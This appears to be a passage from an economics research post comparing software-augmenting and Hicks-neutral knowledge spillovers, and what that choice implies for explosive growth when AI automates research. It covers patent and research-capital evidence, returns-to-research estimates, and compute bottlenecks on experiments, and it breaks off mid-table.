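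Still, the reply shows that the disagreement is over whether there is a limit to how much better design can get out of equipment. Both forms of spillover allow such improvement, but the software-only form caps it at m, the units of new knowledge a machine yields when software is unlimited. The blood test has a similar cap. Nine yes-or-no tests can distinguish at most 2⁹, or 512, cases, so no strategy can guarantee finding the infected sample among 1,000 in fewer than ten tests.

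However, a limit on the number of answers does not limit their value. Ten tests might identify an infected blood sample or the one compound in 1,000 that cures a disease. The model measures knowledge by how much it improves software, and the laws of thermodynamics do not determine how much a given amount of data will improve it.

The software-only form assumes that a machine with unlimited software yields the same amount of new knowledge each year, however much is already known. Suppose it yields one unit. That doubles the productivity of software in production when A is 1, but adds only 1 percent when A is 100, so the percentage improvement is inversely proportional to the knowledge already accumulated. With a neutral spillover of θ = 0.5, the same machine yields ten units when A is 100, a 10 percent improvement. The machine could make the same number of measurements with the same amount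 of energy in both cases, so the dispute is about how much knowledge those measurements yield.

Growiec's position is still reasonable as a default. Instruments can record only a finite amount of data, and eventually better analysis can extract nothing more from it. But the claim that finite data puts a fixed ceiling on useful knowledge is an economic assumption, and the evidence for it has to come from research itself.

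In AI research, computers are the laboratory equipment. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and unreleased models as on final training runs. Results per unit of hardware can improve much faster than the chips do. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Chips that become 40 percent more efficient each year explain a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of about 7 for better algorithms and other changes. These figures are for the use of AI, not for experiments, and a few years of rapid progress cannot show whether the gains will eventually reach a limit.

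### Progress that improves all hardware

In the variant where Growiec lets knowledge improve production hardware too, the hardware input in both sectors is A^κ·K, where κ (kappa) measures how strongly knowledge improves hardware. With κ between 0 and 1, knowledge still improves software more than hardware.

If computers can do all the thinking, software again becomes abundant, and output approaches its hardware ceiling:

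Y → b · A^κ · K

growth rate of K → v·b·A^κ − d

Without the factor A^κ, this growth rate would be the constant G. Now it rises without limit as knowledge accumulates. The research equation changes in the same way:

dA/dt → m · A^(θ+κ) · K

To see how fast the economy accelerates, divide the increase in machines by the increase in knowledge. Depreciation becomes negligible as growth speeds up, so this gives:

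dK/dA → (v·b/m) · A^(−θ)

For θ below 1, K therefore becomes proportional to A^(1−θ). Substituting this into the research equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^κ, so knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, however small κ is. If knowledge is growing at rate g on this path, the time left until then is 1/(κ·g). At a growth rate of 10 percent a year, that is 20 years with κ = 0.5 and 100 years with κ = 0.1.

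Growiec finds that growth also explodes if computers do all the thinking in only one of the two sectors. Even without automation, growth explodes if θ is positive and research uses machines. If θ = 0, human thought remains scarce in research, and knowledge grows at the constant rate q·s. That rate is 10 percent a year in the example economy, compared with 4 percent when κ is zero. If research uses no machines and people do the thinking, growth explodes only when θ + κ is above 1.

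Growiec calls this kind of progress "hypothetical" and leaves it out of the baseline model. Infinite output is physically impossible, so the equations must fail at some point, and Growiec attributes the failure to the assumption that hardware can improve without limit. Growiec and colleagues do accept limited improvements, which can still be large. They cite data showing that the energy use of computers has halved every 1.5 years for 60 years, which amounts to 40 halvings, or roughly a trillionfold gain.

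A limited improvement in production hardware also permanently raises the growth rate, though it does not make growth explode. If A^κ stops rising once it reaches 2, each machine in the example can produce up to 1.2 units of output instead of 0.6. The capital-driven growth rate then rises from 10 percent to 0.25 × 1.2 − 0.05, or 25 percent.

Growiec and colleagues avoid some of these effects by counting better machines as more hardware, because someone has to build each machine before anyone can use it. This works if a new chip that does twice as many calculations as the old one also costs twice as much. If it costs the same, each unit of saving buys twice as much hardware. The investment equation, which turns one unit of saving into one unit of hardware, then needs a factor of 2 in front of v·Y. The capital-driven rate becomes 2 × 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.05, which is again 25 percent. The same improvement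 now enters through the investment equation, so ruling out explosive growth also requires assuming that hardware cannot become cheaper without limit.

### A ceiling on the efficiency of research hardware

A case between the software-only form and a positive neutral spillover fits the physical argument better than either. In this case, knowledge makes research hardware more efficient, but only up to a maximum factor E, and production hardware does not improve.

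Take the example economy with people essential in both sectors and φ = 1.5. Software becomes abundant in laboratories, so each research machine eventually yields 0.1·E units of new knowledge a year. With x again standing for the ratio of knowledge to machines:

growth rate of A = 0.1·E/x

growth rate of K = 0.15·x/(1 + x) − 0.05

Setting the two rates equal gives x² − (E + 0.5)·x − E = 0. For E = 2, the positive solution is x = 3.14, and growth is 0.2/3.14, or 6.4 percent a year. Other values of E give:

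| Maximum efficiency gain (E) | Ratio of knowledge to machines (x) | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (software-only form) | 2 | 5% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 6.4% |
| 10 | 11.4 | 8.8% |
| 200 | 201 | 9.9% |
| No maximum (neutral form, θ = 0.5) | Rises forever | 10% |

More efficient laboratories produce more knowledge per machine, which brings output per machine in production closer to its own ceiling of 0.6. The first improvements raise growth the most, and a 3.75-fold improvement is enough to raise it to 7.5 percent, halfway between the predictions of the two forms. If all research equipment could improve as much as Ho and colleagues expect chips to, growth would be within a tenth of a percentage point of the neutral prediction. Much research equipment probably cannot, and their estimate is for computation per joule, not per machine. But the calculation shows that a ceiling on the productivity of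 research hardware can justify the software-only forecast only if it is low.

This result depends on the example's elasticity of substitution of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.83 and the function fitted to US data, growth with φ above 1 and no automation is about 15 percent. A tenfold improvement in research hardware raises it to about 33 percent, and a 200-fold improvement raises it to about 74 percent. Even a ceiling as high as 200-fold therefore leaves growth far below the neutral form's prediction of about 420 percent. These rates are far above any in the data, but they show that a ceiling matters more when hardware and software can replace each other more easily.

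A ceiling also has no effect until the economy reaches it. Suppose that knowledge improves research hardware by A^0.5 until the improvement reaches its maximum. Starting from 4 percent growth, the example economy without automation takes about 26 years to double the efficiency of its research hardware and almost 60 years to raise it tenfold. Until it reaches the ceiling, it follows the same path as an economy with a neutral spillover of θ = 0.5, so data from those years could not show whether a ceiling exists.

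## What does the evidence say about which research input knowledge improves?

US data give some evidence against a positive neutral spillover, but they cannot distinguish a software-only spillover from a negative neutral one. The most direct estimates suggest that American researchers have become about 1 percent more productive each year, while research capital has not steadily improved. A software-only spillover would produce roughly this pattern, but the estimates depend on how one counts ideas and equipment.

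### Measuring researchers and their equipment

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk estimated an ideas production function for the United States from 1968 to 2019, using research capital and research labour as inputs and patent applications as the measure of output. Growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of capital and labour) is a more common measure, but it also reflects changes such as the movement of sales to more profitable firms. It is also negative in some years, although a flow of new ideas cannot be negative.

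The labour input is the total hours worked by scientists, engineers, technicians, health professionals, social scientists, and people in mathematical and computing occupations. The capital input is the accumulated stock of public and private research and development investment from the national accounts, adjusted for price changes and assuming that 15 percent of the stock wears out each year.

| Series | Average growth per year, 1968–2019 |
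|---|---|
| Patent applications | 3.2% |
| Research capital | 3.4% |
| Research labour | 2.1% |
| Patents in force | 2.4% |

Applications per researcher therefore rose by 1.1 percent a year, while applications per unit of capital fell slightly.

The production function has a constant elasticity of substitution and constant returns to scale, and each input has its own productivity multiplier. A second equation uses spending on each input, which depends on how scarce the input is. With an elasticity of 0.79, for example, doubling the effective amount of capital relative to labour lowers spending on capital relative to labour by 17 percent. Fitting both equations together uses more information than fitting output alone.

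Growiec, McAdam and Mućk tried several assumptions about how the two productivities change over time. The data fit best when labour's productivity grows at a constant rate, estimated at 1.1 percent a year, and capital's follows a long wave. The elasticity is then 0.76 to 0.79. Capital's productivity fell until the early 1980s, rose until the 2000s and then levelled off. The rise coincided with the spread of computers through universities and laboratories. The economists conclude that researchers have been short of sufficiently advanced equipment, and that this shortage can look like a shortage of ideas.

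### From productivity trends to spillovers

These estimates can be roughly translated into θ and φ by using patents in force as the knowledge stock, which then grows 2.4 percent a year. Labour's productivity then grows at φ times this rate under the software-only form and at (1 + θ) times the rate under the neutral form, which also changes capital's at θ times the rate. To match the 1.1 percent for labour, φ must be 0.46 or θ must be −0.54:

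| Spillover | Predicted growth of labour's productivity | Predicted growth of capital's productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Software-only, φ = 0.46 | 1.1% | 0% |
| Neutral, θ = −0.54 | 1.1% | −1.3% |
| Neutral, θ = 0.5 | 3.6% | 1.2% |

The last row fits badly, since neither input's productivity grew that fast. The choice between the other two rows depends on capital, for which the estimates are ambiguous. Labour hours grew 2.1 percent a year and labour productivity 1.1 percent, so effective labour grew 3.2 percent, the same rate as patent applications. With constant returns, effective capital must also have grown by about 3.2 percent, which is 0.2 points less than the measured growth of capital. Capital's productivity was therefore almost flat, as the software-only form predicts.

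However, apart from the wave, the estimated trend in capital's productivity is −1.3 or −1.6 percent a year, depending on the version, which is almost the same as the negative neutral form predicts. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk give this trend little weight because the wave dominates it and no decline is visible over the whole period. The answer therefore depends on whether the improvement of the 1980s and 1990s was a lasting gain or the upward half of a cycle, and fifty years of data contain only one such cycle.

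This ambiguity matters because the two candidate values are close to φ = 0.5 and θ = −0.5, where the choice of form determines whether automating research alone can sustain growth.

### Problems with the estimates

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret and may now file more applications per idea than they did in 1968. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk acknowledge the second possibility. If applications per idea rose by 1 percent a year, the true productivity growth of both inputs would be one percentage point lower, at about 0.1 percent for labour and −1.2 percent for capital. This counting error would therefore affect the estimates in the same way as a neutral spillover.

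The problem remains with other measures of output. With highly cited patents, the three versions that let capital's productivity follow a wave give an elasticity between 0.75 and 0.84. Labour's productivity grows by 0.7 to 0.8 percent a year in two of them and not at all in the third. With total factor productivity growth as the output, the elasticity is about 0.6 and both productivities fall, labour's by 2.5 percent a year and capital's by about 3.5 percent. But this version measures output as one plus the growth rate, so a slowdown from 2 percent to 1 percent counts as a 1 percent fall in output instead of a halving. Output then barely changes, and the estimated productivity declines mostly reflect the growth of the inputs.

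Research labour and research capital also do not match the categories of hardware and software. Research labour leaves out computer programs and includes physical work at the laboratory bench. Research capital covers more than equipment such as microscopes and computers, because the national accounts value research investment by what organisations spend on it, including researchers' pay. If better programs made laboratories more productive in the 1990s, the estimates could attribute the gain to capital, although it belongs to software in the hardware–software framework.

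The equation contains no knowledge stock, so its 1.1 percent time trend is not an estimate of a spillover. The trend could come from better-educated researchers as well as from accumulated knowledge. It also varies with the data used: Growiec, McAdam and Mućk obtained trends from 0.1 to 2.6 percent a year when they used narrower occupations, official research employment or private capital alone. By the translation above, these correspond to values of φ from 0.04 to 1.08, which covers nearly the whole range between the two thresholds for lasting growth.

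### Why elasticity and productivity are hard to separate

A more general difficulty is that the same data can fit many elasticities, a result known as the Diamond–McFadden impossibility theorem. Each year, we observe output and the division of spending between the inputs. For almost any elasticity, there are two productivities that reproduce both observations exactly.

Suppose that research capital doubles relative to labour and that spending on capital falls by 17 percent relative to spending on labour. Depending on the elasticity, this could mean any of the following:

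| Elasticity of substitution | Implied change in capital's productivity relative to labour's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fell by 40% |
| 0.79 | Did not change |
| 0.9 | Rose about 2.6-fold |
| 2 | Fell by 65% |

To choose between these rows, an economist has to restrict how productivity can change. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk assumed that labour's productivity grows steadily and that capital's follows a single smooth wave. These restrictions are sensible and fit the data much better than the simpler versions, but they are assumptions about the same trends that would distinguish the two spillovers. Near an elasticity of one, even such restrictions help little, because spending shares hardly respond to productivity. This is why the earlier estimate had a standard error of 31 percentage points.

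### Research productivity with a single input

The best-known evidence on spillovers comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who compared the growth of productivity with the number of researchers in a range of industries, products and firms. They define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. In Jones's equation without duplication (λ = 1), this is:

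research productivity = c · A^(j−1) = c · A^(−β)

Here β equals 1 − j and is unrelated to the capital exponent in the earlier Cobb–Douglas equations. It is the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology improves by 1 percent.

Computer chips are the clearest case in Bloom and colleagues' work. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while transistor density kept growing at about 35 percent a year, so research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2 and a j of 0.8. For the US economy, they estimate a β of 3.1, so j is −2.1. Keeping growth constant requires about 15 percent more researchers for each doubling of chip density, but 8.6 times as many for each doubling of economy-wide productivity. This gap matters because modellers of AI progress have to choose among such estimates.

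Bloom and colleagues use only one research input. The OECD explains that this input, the "effective number of researchers", is total research spending divided by the wage of scientists. A laboratory that spends a million dollars on a microscope therefore counts as having hired more scientists, so the data cannot show whether knowledge made the microscope or the scientists less productive.

If software limits research, θ and φ are both negative, as with Jones's similar figure. If hardware limits it, the neutral form gives θ = −2.1, while the software-only form predicts that j is zero, which conflicts with the estimate. If we knew that hardware had been the bottleneck throughout, we could use the estimate as evidence for a negative neutral spillover. But combining all research spending into one input hides which input was the bottleneck.

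Taken at face value, the estimate implies that automating research alone cannot sustain exponential growth under either form, because the exponent is negative in every case. This conclusion holds after a correction that lowers the estimate. In Growiec's framework, software receives only part of income, so total factor productivity rises less than one for one with software productivity, A. With software's 56 percent share from the US calibration, a 1 percent rise in A raises total factor productivity by 0.56 percent. Measured against A, β is then 3.1 × 0.56, or 1.7. This makes j about −0.7, and it would be positive only if software's share were below 32 percent.

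How knowledge is measured makes a larger difference. In the data of Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, the number of new patents per researcher rises by 1.1 percent a year, but the percentage growth of the patent stock per researcher falls by 1.3 percent a year. Applying the method of Bloom and colleagues to the second figure gives a β of 1.3/2.4, or about 0.5, and a j of about 0.5. Most of the gap between this j and −2.1 comes from measuring knowledge by patents instead of productivity.

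### Patents per dollar of research

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a newer study by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), separately examines how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. It links US patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their 1977–81 level. The ratio fell among publicly listed companies, which earlier studies often relied on, but these companies own a shrinking share of patents. Citations and breakthrough patents per research dollar ended the period higher in both groups of firms.

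Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patenting changes with its research spending. A 10 percent increase in spending was associated with about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and almost 5 percent more by the 2010s. These are correlations within firms and may not be causal, since a promising discovery could lead a firm to both spend more and patent more.

If patent counts measure ideas accurately, the rising ratio suggests that j is above zero, not −2.1. At −2.1, both forms of spillover predict that growth fades even after research is automated. If j is between 0 and 1 and human thought is the current bottleneck, their predictions differ.

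However, the study does not estimate the spillover. In Fort and colleagues' equation, the economy's knowledge stock affects all firms equally, so its effect is included in a separate term for each five-year period, along with the effects of changes in patent law and business conditions. This term shows a clear long-run decline in only 2 of their 18 specifications, but one of the two is the standard comparison of patents granted with research spending. They measure research input by total spending or payroll, so they too cannot separate the productivity of equipment from that of people.

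Fort and colleagues find that firms with faster patent growth also have faster productivity growth, and that this link has not weakened. Factors common to all firms, however, have reduced growth since about 2002. An article in the magazine Asterisk attributes this to less efficient markets, in which the most productive firms no longer gain customers as they once did. If that is right, productivity growth understates the flow of ideas, and a β of 3.1 is too high. But the article also reports, from a 2025 draft of the study, that the stock-market value of the average patent has fallen, which could be due to less efficient markets or to smaller ideas.

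### Hardware and software in the whole economy

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka were the first to try to measure hardware and software directly, for all US production between 1968 and 2019. They used a database of job characteristics to divide the work in each occupation into manual and cognitive parts. They counted buildings as hardware and intellectual property as software, and split each type of equipment between the two by how manual its users' jobs were.

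By their calculation, software grew 3.5 percent a year and hardware 1.8 percent. But the software figure includes 1.5 points of technological progress, which they assumed improves only software. Without it, software grew 2.0 percent a year, barely faster than hardware. The gap depends less on this assumption in an alternative calculation, which lets the tasks within each job change over time as they did in West Germany. In that calculation, software grew 3.9 percent a year, of which only 0.7 points were assumed progress, and hardware grew 0.7 percent.

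These figures show that the framework can describe US growth, but not whether knowledge augments software or is Hicks-neutral. With software receiving 56 percent of income, software progress of 1.5 percent a year adds 0.84 percent a year to output, and a neutral improvement of 0.84 percent a year would fit average growth equally well. The two versions imply different changes in income shares, but at the chosen elasticity of 0.83 the difference is only about four percentage points over 51 years. The measurement also covers the whole economy rather than research alone, and knowledge might improve hardware in laboratories without doing so in factories.

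The two projects also classify research and development spending in opposite ways. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka count it as software because the national accounts treat it as intellectual property. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk use it to build their stock of research capital, which corresponds to hardware. Until economists settle on a consistent classification, estimates of capital's productivity in research are weak evidence about hardware in Growiec's sense.

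### Data that could distinguish the two forms

The most informative data would show whether results per unit of research equipment keep rising as knowledge grows and software becomes abundant. In the example laboratory with an elasticity of 0.5 and one unit of hardware, the yearly flow of new knowledge would be:

| Knowledge stock | Neutral, θ = 0.5 | Software-only, φ = 1.5 | Neutral, θ = −0.5 | Software-only, φ = 0.5 |
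|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 1.94 | 0.57 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 1.998 | 0.20 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 2.00 | 0.06 | 1.94 |

As knowledge grows, results per unit of equipment level off under the software-only form but keep rising or falling under the neutral form. This difference takes longer to appear when the inputs are easier to substitute for each other. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.8 and φ = 1.5, results per unit of equipment under the software-only form still roughly double, from 3.9 to 8.3, as knowledge grows from 10 to 100. Patents in force grew only about 3.4-fold between 1968 and 2019, so even perfect records of that period might not have shown results levelling off.

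A useful test would need to measure equipment in physical units, such as telescope hours or calculations performed. Price-adjusted spending is less suitable because statisticians may count a better instrument as more capital, which hides the improvement in its productivity. The test would also need to measure results in a constant unit, since percentage improvements can shrink even when the flow of knowledge is steady. Researchers would then have to confirm that equipment was the bottleneck, for example by checking that doubling it roughly doubled the results while extra analysts or programs added little. AI research may be able to meet these conditions before most other fields, because its main equipment is computers and AI could soon make its software abundant.

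## What does the choice change in models of AI that improves AI?

In most current models of AI that improves AI, the form of the spillover does not affect whether progress explodes, because the models either use Cobb–Douglas functions or leave out the computers that researchers need for experiments. The form matters when experiments are essential and the stock of computers is fixed. In that case, if AI researchers are abundant, algorithm quality improves by a constant amount each year under a software-augmenting spillover and by a growing amount under a positive Hicks-neutral one. Even the Hicks-neutral form gives an explosion only if θ is above 1, and none of the software estimates reported below is that high.

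### A feedback loop with one input

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models AI doing all the work of improving AI software on a fixed stock of computers. Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who find further improvements, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the feedback is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating in a "software intelligence explosion".

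Suppose that each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. A single researcher needs two months, after which the same computers can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need one and a half months, and progress accelerates. If each later doubling also took 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Progress accelerates whenever each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

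Forethought measures this with the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. To connect r to the spillover, let A now stand for algorithm quality, and let N be the number of AI researchers that the computers could run when A = 1. If AI labour is the only input, then:

dA/dt = A^θ · (A·N)

The growth rate of A is A^θ·N, which rises over time if θ is positive. Without duplication of effort, r equals 1/(1−θ), so r is above 1 exactly when θ is above 0. As in Jones's equation, there is only one input, so we cannot tell whether the factor A^θ improves the researchers or the research.

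This use of A differs from Growiec's, in which knowledge multiplies human thought as well as programs. Here, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers but do not multiply its human staff. An estimate of the exponent from years when people did the research therefore gives θ, not 1 + θ.

Forethought collects estimates of r from Epoch AI for several kinds of software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a later estimate for language models from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

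| Software | Returns to research (r) | Implied θ |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.71 |

The uncertainty is large. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both slowing and accelerating progress. Slowing progress can still be fast. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year.

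### Feedback through chips and the economy

Better chips also increase the supply of AI systems that do research, and so does a richer economy that buys more chips. Davidson and colleagues combine these feedback loops and find that growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

A simplified version shows how such a condition works. Suppose that AI does a share f of the research in a field, and that research productivity there falls by β percent when technology improves by 1 percent, so that θ = 1 − β. If AI labour grows by 1 percent, research effort grows by f percent, and the field's technology eventually improves by f/β percent. AI labour is the product of algorithm quality, chip quality and the number of chips, so an improvement in any of the three adds to it. Growth explodes if these additions come to more than the original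 1 percent:

f/β (software) + f/β (chips) + e > 1

The last term, e, is the percentage by which the economy increases its stock of chips. Take β = 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy as a whole, as Bloom and colleagues estimated, and β = 1 for software, which lies within the range of the estimates above. If AI also does a share f of the work in production and in general research, and other machines receive a third of income, then e is about 1.48·f. The shares that AI must do before growth explodes are:

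| What AI partly automates | Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research | 5f > 1 | 20% |
| Chip and software research | 6f > 1 | 17% |
| All research and production | 7.48f > 1 | 13% |

The thresholds are low mainly because of chips, where each extra percent of research effort improves the technology by 5 percent in the long run. They hold only if this rate of return continues, but physical limits would eventually stop it.

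Automating software research alone is a borderline case, since full automation with β = 1 makes the sum exactly 1. Adding 5 percent automation everywhere else raises the sum to 1.32. This combination produced infinite growth within six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the general condition for progress to accelerate, which they take from Davidson and colleagues. The condition uses a matrix of how strongly each technology or stock of equipment speeds up the growth of every other. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

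The simplified condition treats f as constant however abundant AI labour becomes, which is equivalent to assuming a Cobb–Douglas function. The form of the spillover therefore does not affect the thresholds.

### Fixed computing power for experiments

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, such as training a small model to test a new method. Suppose that a company has a fixed amount of it, C, and a separate fixed amount for running AI researchers. With a neutral spillover:

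dA/dt = A^θ · Φ(C, A·N)

With the matching software-only spillover, where φ = 1 + θ:

dA/dt = Φ(C, A^φ·N)

If the elasticity of substitution between experiments and AI labour is below one, and φ is positive, AI labour becomes abundant as algorithms improve, and experiments become the bottleneck. With m again standing for the most that one unit of hardware can yield, the two equations approach:

Neutral: dA/dt → m · C · A^θ

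Software-only: dA/dt → m · C

The software-only equation gives A = 1 + m·C·t, starting from A = 1. Algorithm quality rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. In the neutral case, dividing by A^θ and integrating gives:

A^(1−θ) = 1 + (1−θ) · m · C · t

The outcomes are the same as in Jones's equation with a fixed number of researchers. Algorithm quality eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−θ)) if θ is below 1, grows exponentially if θ equals 1, and becomes infinite in finite time if θ is above 1.

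Suppose that AI labour is already abundant and that algorithm quality initially improves at a rate of 100 percent a year, so m·C = 1. As a multiple of its starting level, it then reaches:

| Spillover | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, θ = −0.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Software-only, any positive φ | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Neutral, θ = 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |
| Neutral, θ = 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 |
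| Neutral, θ = 1.5 | 4 | Infinite after year 2 | – |

Any finite, positive value of r implies a θ below 1, so the estimates for software put the economy in the first three rows, where growth fades under both forms. It fades at a different speed under each form, except at θ = 0, which corresponds to the β of 1 used for software above. The choice matters more for chips. Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 implies a θ of 0.8, so with unlimited thinking and fixed laboratory equipment, chip quality would grow with the fifth power of time under the neutral form and only linearly under the software-only form.

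A bottleneck may also take a long time to appear. Suppose θ = 2/3, which corresponds to r = 3, and experiments and AI labour start with equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.83, growth under the neutral form accelerates until algorithms are 32 times as good, when it is a third faster than at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5, it stops accelerating once algorithms are twice as good. Under the software-only form, growth slows from the beginning at both elasticities. Even with an elasticity of 0.83, it falls to a quarter of its initial rate by the time algorithms are 32 times as good.

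If the elasticity is above one, AI researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, for instance by choosing more carefully which ones to run. Both equations then approach a constant times A^(1+θ), as if AI labour were the only input, so growth explodes in both forms if θ is positive.

### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

Whether the two forms differ therefore depends on the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for AI companies. In the notation used here, their model is:

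dA/dt = c · A^θ · F(C, H + A·N)^λ

In their model, H is the number of human researchers, AI can replace them perfectly, and the spillover is neutral. They find that an explosion requires θ + λ > 1 if the elasticity is above one, and θ > 1 if it is below one. They consider the second condition implausible because progress would then explode even if a constant number of people did all the research. With a software-only spillover, an elasticity below one would rule out an explosion at any φ, so their pessimistic conclusion for this case would not depend on whether θ > 1 is plausible.

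To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research computing power per employee with the price of labour relative to computing power. If companies switch strongly to whichever input becomes cheaper, the two are good substitutes.

They obtained two conflicting answers:

| Second input, besides labour | Elasticity | Standard error |
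|---|---|---|
| Research computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Number of experiments near the size of the leading models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The second estimate is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

The answers conflict because the leading models grew quickly. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. But an experiment close to the size of a leading model became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, companies spent more on an input as its price rose, which suggests that they could not replace it with labour.

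The data are weak, especially for the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they set it at a third of each company's training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year and final training runs only 10 percent. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the elasticities, but a change in the ratio over time could.

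Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. If the first is right, the form of the spillover does not affect whether progress explodes. If the second is right, the table for fixed computing power applies almost immediately to research by abundant AI labour.

Elasticities between the two extremes can allow a large speed-up before experiments limit progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that, with an elasticity of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

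Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software currently doubles about every six months. If unlimited AI labour suddenly made progress 30 times as fast, algorithms would improve about 43-fold in the first year under the software-only form and about 475-fold under the neutral form with θ = 0.5. Growth fades in both cases, but the first-year difference would matter for planning.

A Cobb–Douglas function puts no ceiling on research effort, but the need for computing power to run experiments can still weaken the feedback. In one calculation by Ho and Whitfill, computing power has an exponent of about two thirds in AI research, and labour has about one third. Doubling the number of AI researchers while computing power stays fixed then raises research effort by only 26 percent. This cuts the effective returns to software research about threefold, to below 1, so progress would slow after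 automation.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Forethought replies to the bottleneck argument that algorithmic progress has also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Algorithm quality then multiplies experiments as well as AI labour, and constant returns to scale give:

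dA/dt = A^θ · Φ(A·C, A·N) = A^(1+θ) · Φ(C, N)

As in the one-input case, growth explodes if θ is positive, whatever the elasticity. The reply adds a hardware-augmenting spillover. If this spillover is as strong as the improvement in AI labour, the two together are equivalent to a neutral spillover. The reply also avoids the thermodynamic objection to better hardware, because the computers need not perform more operations.

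The form of the original spillover still matters here. If A^θ improves only the software input, the equation becomes Φ(A·C, A^(1+θ)·N). For positive θ and an elasticity below one, this approaches m·C·A, so algorithm quality grows exponentially. Reducing the compute each experiment needs is therefore enough to sustain growth under the software-only form, but not to cause an explosion.

Better algorithms might also increase the effective computing power for experiments by less than they increase AI labour. If algorithm quality multiplies experimental computing power by only A^κ, with κ below 1, the neutral equation approaches m·C·A^(θ+κ), and an explosion requires θ + κ > 1. With the θ of 0.47 for language models, κ must be above 0.53. The software-only equation approaches m·C·A^κ, and growth fades.

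Whitfill and Wu give a reason why κ might be zero. A company that learns to train models more efficiently usually trains a better model, rather than the same model with less computing power. If experiments are informative only when they are close in size to the new leading model, each one still uses the same fraction of the company's computing power, so the company can run no more useful experiments than before.

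The disagreement is thus partly about whether small experiments predict how large models behave. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu hold this factor constant, but AIs that extrapolated from small runs better than human researchers do would raise it.

Some evidence suggests that researchers who test new methods only on small models miss much of the methods' value. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that improvements in the main phase of training made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year and leading models about 2.5 times. But companies were building ever larger models, which may be why they found methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed stock of computers, they would have reason to look for other methods.

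In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop improving AI until the company has enough computing power to use them. Let A be algorithm quality and T be training computing power, and suppose that capabilities equal the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. With T fixed, capabilities can never exceed T², however good the algorithms become. The form of the spillover then affects how soon AI reaches this limit but not what AI can eventually do.

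### When people are the bottleneck

In the models so far, AI can do all the thinking. Davidson and colleagues also consider bottlenecks from tasks that AI cannot yet do, and find that growth can still explode if automation spreads through these tasks fast enough.

Tadepalli makes this condition precise for AI research with fixed computing power and a fixed number of people. In the model, AI progress raises both efficiency (the amount of research AI does with a given amount of computing power) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do). The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61 in the main calibration. A neutral spillover, the factor A^(1−β), also multiplies all research output.

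An explosion requires both effects to be strong enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people must do hold everything else back. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Each effect therefore has its own return, which must be above 1:

| | What must more than double when cumulative research doubles | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
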